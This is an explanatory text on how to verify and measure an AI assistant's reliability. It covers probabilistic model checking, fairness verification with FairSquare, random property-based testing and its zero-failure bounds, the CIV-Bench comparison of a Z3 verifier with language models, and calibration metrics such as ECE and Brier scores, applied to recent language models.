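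This is a proof by enumeration, but it enumerates cases and their labels instead of a model's states. It has no sampling error because it includes every case. The arithmetic is also easy, at least for ECE. For some other measures, such as the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor, *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* describes no clear way to compute the exact value efficiently.

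"If every question counts equally" is an assumption about how often staff ask each question. Ten of the answers marked 0.9 are wrong. If those ten make up half of the 0.9 answers staff receive, staff will find that answers marked 0.9 are right only half the time. The company could weight the questions by last year's log, which would give an exact figure for last year. Using that figure for next year assumes that staff will ask the same questions in the same proportions.

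A benchmark is also a finite list with every answer marked. The ECE computed on 1,000 benchmark questions exactly describes one run on those questions, but it is an estimate, with sampling error, of the ECE on other questions. The same issue comes up in research on whether programs treat groups of people fairly. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2016) point out in *Fairness as a Program Property* that defining fairness on a fixed dataset makes it easier to verify but leaves open whether the dataset represents the population.

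### Models that include probabilities

Probabilistic model checking replaces the list of cases with a model of how often things happen, usually a discrete-time Markov chain. *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL* (2022) defines the chain as a finite set of states and a function R(s, s′) that gives the probability of a step from s to s′. The probabilities of the steps out of any state add up to 1. PRISM is a model checker for such systems. Wayne gives the example of checking that a group of computers reaches agreement at least 20% of the time.

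An engineer could write the tax example as a chain in which every answer gets a score of 0.8:

1. From the start, the chain moves to "office procedures" with probability w and to "tax" with probability 1 − w.
2. From "office procedures" it moves to "right" with probability 1.
3. From "tax" it moves to "right" with probability 0.6 and to "wrong" with probability 0.4.

The checker computes the probability of reaching "right" as 0.6 + 0.4w. With w = 0.5 this is exactly 0.8, which proves that the assistant in the model is calibrated. With w = 0.2 the checker would prove that it is not calibrated. For an assistant with several scores, the calibration condition at 0.8 involves a conditional probability, which some tools don't support. *HyperPCTL* (2018), which introduces a language for comparing probabilities across executions, leaves conditional probabilities for future work. An equivalent condition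 without them is that the probability that an answer is right and has a score of 0.8 equals 0.8 times the probability of that score.

These results are theorems about numbers that the engineer typed in, so they describe the real system only as accurately as those numbers do. Suppose the 0.6 comes from marking 100 tax answers, of which 60 were right. The usual 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points. Tax makes up half the questions, so the calculated accuracy of 80% has a margin of about 5 points, even if every other number is exact and the checker does the arithmetic without rounding.

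When a chain is too large for an exact calculation, researchers can use statistical model checking, which means simulating the chain many times and counting the results. *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties* (2019) defines its conditions on the same kind of chain, with the transition probabilities given. Running more simulations makes the answer more accurate for the chain but adds no evidence about the questions that staff ask, because every simulated question comes from the model.

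An engineer who doesn't know the mix could leave it open. The model is then a Markov decision process, in which some steps have probabilities and others are free choices made by a rule called a scheduler. If the scheduler always chooses tax, only 60% of the answers are right, so calibration doesn't hold for every scheduler. A checker could instead look for a scheduler that makes the assistant calibrated. Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah (2020), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes*, introduce a language for such questions and show that no algorithm can answer all of them, though their methods can prove or refute some. Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism*, find that the problem becomes solvable for a related language if the scheduler must always make the same choice in the same state. In the tax example, only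 two schedulers meet this restriction, one that always picks tax and one that always picks office procedures, and neither produces the even mix that calibration requires.

Assuming a range for the mix of questions is more practical because it is a weaker assumption. If the company is confident that between 40% and 60% of the questions are about office procedures, the share of right answers is between 76% and 84%, and the gap is at most 0.04. This theorem still assumes that the accuracy on each type is known.

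### FairSquare and the choice of population

Research on fairness illustrates how much depends on the assumed distribution. *FairSquare* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) presents a tool of the same name that takes two programs as input. One makes decisions about people, and the other, called the population model, generates imaginary people whose characteristics occur with realistic frequencies. The tool then tries to prove or disprove a statement about the decisions, such as that the first program hires minority applicants at more than 90% of the rate at which it hires everyone else.

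In the worked example, the decision program hires anyone from a top-five college, and anyone whose college rank exceeds their years of experience by less than five. It never uses ethnicity. The population model gives each person an ethnicity, a college rank and years of experience, and moves minority applicants five places down the college ranking. Each person is a point in three-dimensional space, and the people the program hires fill a region of it. The probability of being hired is the volume of that region, weighted by how common each kind of person is.

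FairSquare fills the region with boxes, whose weighted volumes are easy to compute. The total is a lower bound on the probability. Filling the space outside the region gives an upper bound. The tool adds boxes until the bounds are close enough to decide the question. It proves that the program is unfair by this definition. When the programmers change the second rule to give experience five times as much weight, FairSquare proves that the new version is fair.

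The larger experiment used 13 programs that predict whether a person has a high income, and three population models. The first model treats a person's characteristics as independent. The second allows correlations between them, and the third adds a constraint to the second. A program counted as fair if women received the high-income prediction at more than 85% of the rate for men. FairSquare solved 32 of the 39 combinations within its time limit, proving 21 fair and 11 unfair.

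One small decision tree was provably fair under the first population model and provably unfair under the other two. In all, six of the 13 programs were fair under one model and unfair under another. These proofs are all correct, because each is about a different population. Yet all three models came from the same income dataset. The researchers had plenty of data, but the verdict still depended on how they turned it into a distribution.

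*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018), which presents a faster tool based on sampling, says that FairSquare "never responds incorrectly". This is a fair description of a proof tool, but it means that the answer is correct for the population model, which somebody has to supply for both tools.

The fairness statements that FairSquare checks concern only who the people are and what the program decides, so a distribution over people is enough for its population model. Calibration also depends on whether each answer is right, so a proof of calibration would need a population model that generates questions together with their correct answers. Nobody has a program that can do this for most of what staff ask an assistant.

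Albarghouthi and colleagues suggested in 2016 that a government agency could publish an official population model, perhaps from census data, and require companies to prove that their programs are fair under it. Anyone could then examine the assumption, and companies could repeat the proofs when the census changes. The company with the assistant could likewise publish its expected mix of questions and its accuracy on each type, then prove a limit on the calibration gap. To get the accuracy figures, it would have to mark a sample of real answers.

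## What random inputs show about an invariant

Engineers also use sampling to check invariants. They run the software on randomly generated inputs and check the condition each time, rather than visiting every reachable state of a model. Programmers call this property-based testing. It works on real code and takes little effort, but people can easily mistake a message such as "passed 100 tests" for a proof.

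*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) describes a Haskell tool of the same name, which programmers have since rewritten for around 40 languages. The user supplies a generator, which produces random inputs, and a condition that is true or false for each input. By default QuickCheck tries 100 inputs. If the condition is false for one of them, it stops and prints that input.

In one QuickCheck example, joining two lists and reversing the result gives the same list as reversing each one and joining them in the opposite order. If a programmer forgets to swap the order, QuickCheck can refute the mistaken rule on the first test, with the lists [2] and [−2, 1]. Joining them and reversing the result gives [1, −2, 2], but the mistaken rule gives [2, 1, −2].

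Random counterexamples are often much larger than this and hard to understand, so Andy Gill, an early user, added a step now known as shrinking. When a test fails, the tool tries smaller versions of the input to find one that still fails. For the company's assistant, an input would be a random sequence of steps. In the faulty version that can act while a request is pending, a test might fail on *submit, refuse, reset, submit, act*. Shrinking could cut this to *submit, act*, the path that breadth-first search found, though it doesn't guarantee the shortest path.

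### One failure, many passes

A single failing input refutes the invariant if the software could receive that input and the condition is the one the programmer meant. Either assumption can be wrong, and Claessen and Hughes found that the errors they uncovered were split roughly evenly among the input generator, the condition and the program.

No number of passes proves the invariant, because the next input might fail. Passes do limit how common failures can be. Suppose each random input has probability p of breaking the condition, independently of the others. The probability that n inputs all pass is then

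(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is large, a long run of passes is very unlikely. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which the run would have a probability of exactly 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the formula 3/n to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, as long as they have operated on more than 30 patients.

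QuickCheck's 100 passes therefore put an upper limit of about 3% on the failure rate. The limit falls to 0.3% with 1,000 passes and 0.0003% with a million. It never reaches zero, so these passes can't prove an invariant, which allows no failures.

The 95% means that if the failure rate were above 0.3%, fewer than 5% of such test runs would pass. This is different from a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.3%. To calculate a probability for the rate, an engineer has to start with some belief about it. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, show that the two approaches can require almost the same number of tests. Their example is software that shuts down a nuclear reactor and must fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The standard calculation requires 4,603 demands without a failure for 99% confidence.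 If the engineer starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, the number is 4,602.

Littlewood and Wright worry more about what happens after a failure. If the owner keeps repeating the same test, even a system that is too unreliable will eventually pass. They would make the next test depend on the earlier result. If the first failure comes on demand 1,000, the repaired software has to complete another 5,635 demands without a failure, about a thousand more than the original test required. A company that reruns its random tests until they pass, and reports only the last run, ignores the evidence from the earlier failures.

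The method is impractical for very low failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Waiting for a single failure would take about ten billion hours, or more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years.

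### The failure rate depends on the generator

Butler and Finelli point out that software doesn't wear out. It is either correct or incorrect, and its failures look random only because its inputs are. The failure rate therefore depends on both the software and the source of its inputs. If random tests put a limit of 0.3% on the failure rate, that limit applies to inputs from the same generator and may be badly wrong for inputs from other sources.

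In the reactor example, the limit applies to real use because the owner had a simulator and everyone agreed that its demands were statistically representative of real ones. Most generators are much cruder. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into a sorted list. QuickCheck generated random lists and threw away any that were not sorted, which left mostly very short ones. All 100 tests passed, but only 19 used a list with more than one element. In another program, more than 95% of the relevant tests were of one easy kind. Claessen and Hughes warn that such results give "a false sense of security", and they recommend checking what the generator produces and writing a better generator.

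A fault can also hide from a generator that has nothing obviously wrong with it. Suppose the company's approving program looks at 12 yes/no facts about each invoice, such as whether the supplier is new and whether the amount is in a foreign currency. Because of a bug, one particular combination of the 12 gets a payment through without approval. If the generator sets each fact by a fair coin toss, that combination comes up with probability 1/2¹² = 1/4096, and the probability that 1,000 draws all miss it is

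(4095/4096)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78.

The test will probably pass even though the permission claim is false. The 0.3% limit is still correct, since the failure rate is about 0.024%.

Enumeration is certain to find this bug within 4,096 runs. The same number of random draws would miss it 37% of the time, because random draws repeat some combinations and skip others. Random testing needs about 12,270 draws for a 95% chance of finding it.

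Suppose the combination describes a routine monthly bill that makes up 5% of the company's real invoices. The failure rate in use is then 5%, about 200 times the rate under coin tosses. The company could avoid this by drawing its test inputs from last year's invoices, which would almost certainly expose the bug within 1,000 draws. But this wouldn't help if no honest supplier had ever sent the combination. A fraudster who discovered the combination could send it every time, and the failure rate on those invoices would be 100%.

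### CIV-Bench

How often random testing misses faults depends on the faults. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, compares random testing with other methods on CIV-Bench, a benchmark of 832 sets of clinical rules, each with a safety property. Some rule sets recommend drugs and must never recommend two that are dangerous together. Others follow a patient over several visits and must not drop a recorded need before someone has dealt with it. The researchers established by enumeration that the property fails in 612 of the rule sets and holds in the other 220. They confirmed every violation by running the rules on a concrete example.

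Their verifier uses Z3, a solver that takes a list of logical constraints and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. The constraints are the rules and the negation of the safety property, so any solution is a counterexample. If there is no solution, the property holds for every input. For patients with several visits, the verifier checks sequences of events up to a fixed length and, within a time limit, tries to prove the property by induction for longer ones. If Z3 can't decide, the verifier should abstain.

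The researchers compared this with 1,000 random inputs (or random sequences of events) per rule set, and with the verdicts of two language models that read the rules. The models were GPT-5.5, the strongest available to the researchers at the time, and Qwen3-8B, a small model that runs on a local computer.

| Method | Violations found, of 612 | False alarms, of 220 | Average time per rule set |
|---|---|---|---|
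| Verifier with Z3 | 612 | 0 | 0.003 seconds |
| 1,000 random inputs | 569 (93.0%) | 0 | 0.004 seconds |
| GPT-5.5 | 612 | 0 | 5.9 seconds |
| Qwen3-8B | 602 (98.4%) | 11 | 30.2 seconds |

Random testing raised no false alarms because it reports a violation only when it has found an input that causes one. Its only errors were passing 43 faulty rule sets.

Those 43 were the deep ones, where depth usually means the number of conditions that must coincide or the number of visits a violation must span. Random testing found every violation up to depth four, but only 56.5% at depth six and 35.7% at depth twelve. It did find every violation at depth eight, where the mix of items was different. There were also few deep items. The published margins of error imply about 14 at depth twelve, of which random testing found five.

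The drop at depth six is less surprising given that the realistic violations random testing missed were in the rules for patients with several visits, where a violation requires a specific sequence of events. If five kinds of event were equally likely at each step, a particular sequence of six would have a probability of 1 in 15,625. By comparison, six yes/no conditions coincide on average once in 64 uniform draws, so 1,000 draws would almost never miss that combination. The number of steps in a fault is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to hit unless we also know how many choices there are at each step.

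Physicians missed deep violations too. Three of them reviewed 30 of the rule sets, and by majority vote they caught 16 of the 20 violations, including one of the four at depth six. Random testing caught 18 of the 20 on the same rule sets.

### Same score, different evidence

The researchers had predicted that the verifier would find more violations than the other automated methods, but GPT-5.5 found just as many. They conclude that the verifier differs in the evidence it returns, which is either a proof covering every input, a counterexample, or an inconclusive result.

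The difference between Z3's evidence and GPT-5.5's matters only when GPT-5.5 judges that a property holds. When GPT-5.5 reported a violation, it also gave an example, and anyone can confirm the violation by running the rules on that example. That evidence is as good as Z3's. But when GPT-5.5 judges that a property holds, there is no example to run, so the only reason to believe the verdict is the model's record on other rule sets. Such a record may not carry over to harder ones. Qwen3-8B, like GPT-5.5, found all 528 violations in the realistic clinical rule sets, but it then gave 17 wrong verdicts on rule sets designed to require heavy computation. Z3's answer doesn't depend on its record, because it follows from the rules of the particular case.

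That argument depends on the verifier's code being correct. During the study, the researchers found that the verifier had been reporting "holds" when Z3 timed out, even though a timeout proves nothing. They fixed this before the final results. The bug is a good reason to test a verifier on cases with known answers, which is perhaps the most useful thing the benchmark does.

CIV-Bench is less useful for predicting how the methods would compare in a hospital. Its rule sets are artificial, and one of the researchers, a physician, wrote the safety properties. The researchers found the right answer to every case by enumeration, so plain enumeration would also have scored 100%. The benchmark can't show what happens when a rule set is too large to enumerate or when a property is wrong.

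The researchers tried the verifier on three published medical guidelines. For the guideline on young infants with fever, it proved that their version of the rules was safe for all 1,696 combinations of age and test results. They then deliberately left out one blood test, and the verifier found that the rules would wrongly send a 22-day-old baby home. This is better evidence that the method suits real clinical rules, though the researchers chose the error themselves.

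### What the confidence interval describes

The preprint reports a score of 100% for the verifier, with a 95% confidence interval of 99.4% to 100%. The interval estimates the share of faulty rule sets the verifier would catch in a larger population, assuming the 612 tested are a sample of similar ones. It does not mean that each proof has up to a 0.6% chance of being wrong. With no misses in 612 cases, the 3/n rule gives a similar result, an upper limit of about 0.5% on the share the verifier would miss.

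A proof that one rule set never recommends a dangerous pair of drugs involves no sampling. Adding ten thousand more rule sets to the benchmark would narrow the interval without making the proof any stronger. The interval can measure how dependable the verifier's code is, which is worth knowing after the bug with the time limit.

Even this requires some care, because the rule sets are not a random sample from any population. The researchers wrote programs to generate them and chose how many of each depth to include. The 93.0% for random testing also depends on that choice. It would have been 100% with only shallow violations and about 36% with only violations at depth twelve.

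### When to sample anyway

Sampling is often the only practical option when there are too many cases to enumerate. Nobody can search the 95 trillion states of an assistant with twenty requests at once, but a program can quickly try thousands of random sequences of steps. Neural networks raise the same difficulty. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) explain that no efficient algorithm is likely to exist for finding exactly which inputs to a network are safe. They instead draw n random inputs from a region, and if all of them are safe, they conclude with confidence 1 − Rⁿ that at least a fraction R of the region is safe. This is the zero-failure bound again, and for n = 1,000 and R = 0.997 it gives 95% confidence. The guarantee is "provable" because the bound is a theorem, but it allows up to 0.3%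 of the region to be unsafe.

Random tests can also run the real software, including the parts a model leaves out. The company could connect its payment program to a simulated network that times out at random. This test might well expose the double payment the assistant's model can't show.

Sampling is a quick way to find obvious mistakes before attempting a proof. Claessen and Hughes used it this way when designing circuits with Lava, a tool that can pass a circuit to a theorem prover. A proof about a large multiplier could take a long time, so they ran QuickCheck first and called the prover only at the end. Random testing also found errors that their proofs would have missed. They had been verifying their adders only for the input sizes they used, but QuickCheck chose sizes at random and often showed that they had forgotten to define one of the cases.

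## How calibration is measured on a sample

The company can mark only some of its assistant's answers, so it has to estimate calibration from a sample. The usual procedure is:

1. Draw a sample of the questions that staff ask.
2. Record the assistant's confidence in each answer.
3. Mark each answer right (1) or wrong (0).
4. Sort the answers into bins, which are groups with similar confidence.
5. In each bin, find the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers.
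6. Multiply each gap by the share of answers in its bin, and add up the results.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes three sources for a model's confidence. The first is the probability that the model assigns to its own text. A language model gives a probability to each token, or small piece of text, that it writes, so an answer of three tokens with probability 0.9 each has a probability of 0.9³, or about 0.73. Researchers often adjust this for length, which brings it back to 0.9. The second is a number that the model states when asked, as the company's assistant does. The third is behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. A model can be well calibrated by one of these and badly calibrated by another, so a calibration figure is hard to interpret unless the paper identifies the source it used.

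The person checking the answers can also make mistakes. Suppose the assistant is right on 80% of the answers to which it assigns 0.8 confidence, and the checker misjudges one answer in twenty. The checker will count 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77% as right. The assistant will then appear overconfident by 3 percentage points, however large the sample is.

### From marked answers to one number

The total from the last step is the binned ECE. If bin b holds n_b of the n answers, with average confidence v̄_b and share right ȳ_b, then

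binned ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |ȳ_b − v̄_b|.

The exact ECE compares only answers with the same score. A sample may contain very few answers with any given score, particularly if the scores have many decimal places, so researchers pool answers whose scores are close together.

Suppose the company marks 200 answers and uses three bins.

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Share right | Gap | Weight × gap |
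|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 40 | 0.52 | 22 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.2 × 0.03 = 0.006 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 60 | 0.71 | 39 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.3 × 0.06 = 0.018 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 100 | 0.91 | 84 | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.5 × 0.07 = 0.035 |

The binned ECE is 0.006 + 0.018 + 0.035 = 0.059. The assistant is slightly underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two, but the ECE doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence.

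*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) did much to popularize this measure, applying it with 15 equal-width bins to image and document classifiers. Most of these networks had an ECE between 4% and 10%, although earlier research had found neural networks to be well calibrated. One network had an ECE of 16.5% on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. Dividing the network's raw scores by a single well-chosen number before converting them to probabilities reduced this to 1.3%. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the classifiers are much older than today's language models, but many papers still use the same formula.

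### Why a perfect assistant scores above zero

Take a bin of 100 answers, all with confidence 0.8, from an assistant that is perfectly calibrated. The number of right answers will usually be near 80 but seldom exactly 80. The standard deviation of the share is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04,

and the average absolute gap is about 0.8 times this, or 0.032. Because the formula ignores the sign of each gap, a bin with too many right answers can't make up for one with too few. If 15 bins each have about this much noise, the ECE will be about 0.03 on average, even though the true value is zero.

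Halving the noise would take four times as many answers, so reducing it from 0.03 to 0.003 would take a hundred times as many, or 150,000 instead of 1,500.

A perfectly calibrated assistant with the same confidence scores would get an ECE of about 0.038 on average, so the company's ECE of 0.059 on 200 answers is weaker evidence of miscalibration than it appears.

### The number of bins

With 1,500 answers and a true rate of 0.8 in every bin, the ECE from noise alone depends heavily on the number of bins.

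| Bins | Answers in each | Average ECE of a perfectly calibrated assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 0.008 |
| 15 | 100 | 0.032 |
| 60 | 25 | 0.063 |
| 150 | 10 | 0.097 |

Large bins can hide real errors. Suppose half the answers in a bin have a score of 0.81 and are right 91% of the time, while the other half have a score of 0.89 and are right 79% of the time. The average score and the share of right answers are both 0.85, so the gap for the bin is zero even though each score is off by 0.10. In the company's sample, merging all three bins into one reduces the ECE from 0.059 to 0.047, because the underconfident answers partly offset the overconfident ones.

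In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that, apart from sampling noise, binning either lowers the measured calibration error or leaves it unchanged. They also show that for any fixed set of bins, some predictor has a binned error of zero and a true error of at least 0.49. That is a worst case, but binning also understated the error of an image classifier they tested. With 15 bins the measured error was about 0.02, while finer bins showed that the error was at least twice as high.

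The measurement also depends on where the bin boundaries lie. If an assistant gives nearly every answer a confidence above 0.9, ten bins of equal width put almost the whole sample in the top bin. Some researchers instead choose boundaries that put the same number of answers in each bin. This avoids bins with only two or three answers, though it doesn't remove the noise.

*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* suggests adding the bin width to the binned ECE. Apart from sampling noise, the total is an upper limit on the average distance between the scores and those of the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor. With 15 equal-width bins this adds 0.067, so an ECE of 0.02 shows only that the distance is at most 0.087.

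### Subtracting the noise

It is possible to estimate how much noise contributes and subtract it. This is easier with squared gaps than with absolute ones. For a perfectly calibrated bin of 100 answers with confidence 0.8, the average squared gap is 0.8 × 0.2 / 100 = 0.0016, and all of it is noise. Kumar and colleagues study an estimator from weather forecasting that makes this correction in each bin:

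Σ_b (n_b / n) · [ (v_b − ȳ_b)² − ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b) / (n_b − 1) ].

Here v_b is the score that every answer in the bin receives. The second term estimates the noise from the data. For a perfectly calibrated assistant, the two terms cancel on average.

The correction greatly reduces the company's result. If we treat each bin's average confidence as its score, the weighted squared gaps add up to 0.0037 and the corrections to 0.0031, which leaves 0.0006. Taking the square root to return to the scale of a gap gives about 0.025, compared with 0.061 without the correction. With only 200 answers, the corrected figure is still rough, and in some samples the corrected total would be negative.

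The correction also reduces the number of extra answers that finer bins require. Kumar and colleagues show that, with the correction, the sample needed to measure a given squared error grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of bins, rather than to the number itself. Going from 15 bins to 60 thus requires about twice as many answers instead of four times as many.

This estimator assumes that all the answers in a bin have the same score. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *T-Cal*, present one that allows scores to vary within a bin. With dᵢ = yᵢ − vᵢ for each answer, it is

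Σ_b (n_b / n) · [ (Σ dᵢ / n_b)² − Σ dᵢ² / n_b² ],

where the inner sums run over the answers in bin b. Squaring the average of the dᵢ multiplies each of them by every other and also by itself. A number multiplied by itself is never negative, so these products raise the total even when the assistant is perfectly calibrated. The second term removes them. What remains are products of different answers, and for independent answers from a calibrated assistant these average zero. In a bin with just two answers, for example, the whole bracket reduces to d₁d₂/2.

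Without the correction, a miscalibrated predictor can get a lower, and so better, average score than a perfectly calibrated one. Lee and colleagues construct an example in which the predictor is underconfident. The true rates are therefore closer to 0 or 1 than its predicted probabilities, and outcomes at such rates vary less. With the number of bins they use, this reduction in noise lowers the score by more than the miscalibration raises it.

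Neither formula corrects the usual ECE, which averages absolute gaps. Kumar and colleagues offer an approximate correction for the usual ECE, but Lee and colleagues say that no one yet knows how to remove the bias of their own absolute-gap estimator. A corrected squared error is therefore not directly comparable with an ordinary ECE from another paper.

### Measuring without bins

A tiny change in the scores can move answers across a bin edge. *A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* illustrates this with an example similar to this one. An assistant answers two questions equally often. Its answer to the first has a score of 0.49 and is always wrong, and its answer to the second has a score of 0.51 and is always right. The exact ECE is 0.49. With ten equal bins, an edge at 0.5 separates the two scores, and the binned ECE is also 0.49. With 15 equal bins, both scores fall in the middle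 bin, where the average score and the share of right answers are both 0.5, so the binned ECE is 0.

The exact ECE also exaggerates the miscalibration. If the assistant moved each score by 0.01, giving both answers 0.5, the ECE would fall from 0.49 to zero.

Smooth calibration error avoids these jumps. It is defined as

smCE = max over w of E[ w(v) · (y − v) ],

where w is a function that assigns each score a weight between −1 and 1. The weights of two scores may differ by no more than the scores themselves do. If w could be any function with values between −1 and 1, the best choice would be 1 wherever the assistant is underconfident and −1 wherever it is overconfident, and the result would be exactly the ECE. The limit on w prevents such sudden switches, so errors in opposite directions at nearly equal scores largely cancel, while an error that persists over a wide range of scores still counts.

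In the example, the weights at 0.49 and 0.51 can differ by at most 0.02. The smooth calibration error is therefore 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.49, or about 0.005. This value describes the assistant much better, since its scores need to move by only 0.01 to be calibrated.

On a sample, the average over the marked answers replaces E, and linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the best w. The result doesn't depend on a choice of bins, but it still contains noise. Because w can give every score the same weight, 1 or −1, the measure is always at least as large as the overall gap between average confidence and accuracy. Even for a perfectly calibrated assistant that always states 0.8, that gap averages 0.008 over samples of 1,500 answers.

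### Intervals by resampling

A calibration figure should come with an interval that shows how much it might vary from sample to sample. The usual method is the bootstrap. A program draws 1,500 answers at random from a set of 1,500 marked answers, putting each one back before the next draw, so some answers appear several times and others not at all. It computes the ECE of the new sample and repeats the process, often 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results give a 95% interval.

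A bootstrap interval doesn't correct the upward bias of ECE and can make it worse. Suppose a perfectly calibrated assistant has a measured ECE of about 0.032 on 15 bins of 100 answers. Each resample adds noise to what is already in the data, so the resampled ECEs average about 0.045. The interval runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.06 and excludes the true value of zero, which a reader could easily mistake for proof of miscalibration.

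For that question, Lee and colleagues recommend consistency resampling instead. It resamples the scores but draws new labels at random, so that an answer with a score of 0.8 is right with probability 0.8. The resulting ECE values show what a perfectly calibrated assistant would get from a sample of this size. In the example, 95% of them fall between about 0.02 and 0.044, so a measured ECE of 0.03 gives no reason to doubt the assistant's calibration.

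Both methods must resample the independent units. If the company asks its assistant the same 200 questions three times, it has 600 answers but only 200 questions. It should resample whole questions, each with its three answers, or the interval will be too narrow. Resampling also can't account for questions staff will ask next month that nobody asked during the sampling period.

### What a low ECE leaves out

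An assistant that puts its overall accuracy beside every answer has an ECE of zero, however uninformative that number is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can push its ECE towards zero in this way. The same trick doesn't work on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between score and label:

Brier score = (1/n) · Σᵢ (vᵢ − yᵢ)².

Suppose two assistants are right on 80% of questions and both are perfectly calibrated. One always gives a confidence of 0.8. The other gives 0.95 to half its answers and 0.65 to the rest. Both have an ECE of zero, but their expected Brier scores are 0.16 and about 0.14. The second score is lower because that assistant's confidence is more informative. The Brier score depends on accuracy and informativeness as well as calibration, so a perfectly calibrated assistant scores zero only if it is always certain.

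A low overall ECE can also hide errors within groups. In the earlier example with equal numbers of questions about office procedures and tax, the ECE is zero, yet the confidence of 0.8 is off by 0.2 in both groups. The company would notice only if it computed the gap for each topic separately, which leaves fewer answers in each bin and makes the estimates noisier.

Splitting a sample by the true answer shows which mistakes a model makes confidently, but it can't establish miscalibration. *Safety-Flag* (2026) measures the calibration of language models that decide whether a text is harmful. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that flags too much, the ECE is 0.030 on harmful texts and 0.730 on harmless ones. Even a perfectly calibrated model would show a difference of this kind. Suppose a model flags 100 texts with a confidence of 0.8, and 80 of them are harmful. It is calibrated on the 100 flags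 together, but it is right on all 80 harmful texts and wrong on all 20 harmless ones, so the gaps between its confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0.8. Llama's ECE of 0.368 on all the texts together is stronger evidence of miscalibration.

In *Safety-Flag*, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest overall ECE, 0.127, but it also misses the largest share of harmful texts among the ranked models. The bootstrap intervals for the two models don't overlap, and bins with equal numbers of texts give the same ranking. These figures use the probabilities that the models assign to their own output. Every model is better calibrated when it instead states its confidence from 1 to 10.

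### Results for current language models

Developers rarely publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the technical reports and model cards for nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They describe their review as an illustration, so there may be exceptions. Most of the evidence from 2026 comes from separate research papers.

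In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of how AI agents answer questions, models stated their confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers in the top bin, from 90 to 100. In the "clean" condition, its 123 answers in that bin had an average confidence of 98.5%, but 82.9% were right. This gap of nearly 16 percentage points is very unlikely to be noise, since a simple 95% margin of error on the accuracy is about 7 points. Fable 5, an Anthropic model, was close to calibrated in the same condition.

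The audit excludes answers given without a numerical confidence, 14 of which were wrong. This can make a model look better calibrated than it is if the model omits the number when it has difficulty with a question.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, report a far larger gap for ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. They asked the model to choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving, and then to state a probability of success for each. The stated probabilities averaged 0.617, but the success rate was 0.103. The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score was 0.351.

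The choice of bins hardly matters here. When a model is overconfident in every bin, the binned ECE equals the average confidence minus the accuracy, which is 0.514 here. Sampling noise is small compared with that gap, since a success rate near 10% on about 100 problems has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Unlike the ECE, the Brier score shows that the model's individual probabilities were of very little help in predicting which conjectures it would solve. The model scored 0.351, and stating 0.617 for every conjecture would have scored about 0.357.

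But the result shouldn't be extended to ordinary questions. The model predicted whether it would succeed, rather than giving its confidence in a finished answer. It also picked the problems itself, and anyone who picks the problems that look most solvable will tend to include ones whose difficulty they have underestimated. Two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol have gaps of 0.16 and 0.51 on very different tasks, and neither figure can replace a measurement on the questions that the company's staff ask.

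*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) has models fill gaps in proofs and rate their confidence, with 5 as the highest level. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, while several other models are above 0.4. At the highest confidence level, however, the error is 0.008 for GPT-5.2 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1. On this evidence, someone who plans to use only the most confident answers should prefer GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 4.5 is only 41% accurate on the task, so its fairly low ECE doesn't mean that its proofs are reliable.

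ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. A quarter of the questions are nearly impossible to answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each model answered every question three times and stated a probability from 0 to 100. If a response contained no usable answer, the researchers gave it a random answer with a confidence of 25%, so that a model couldn't improve its score by refusing hard questions.

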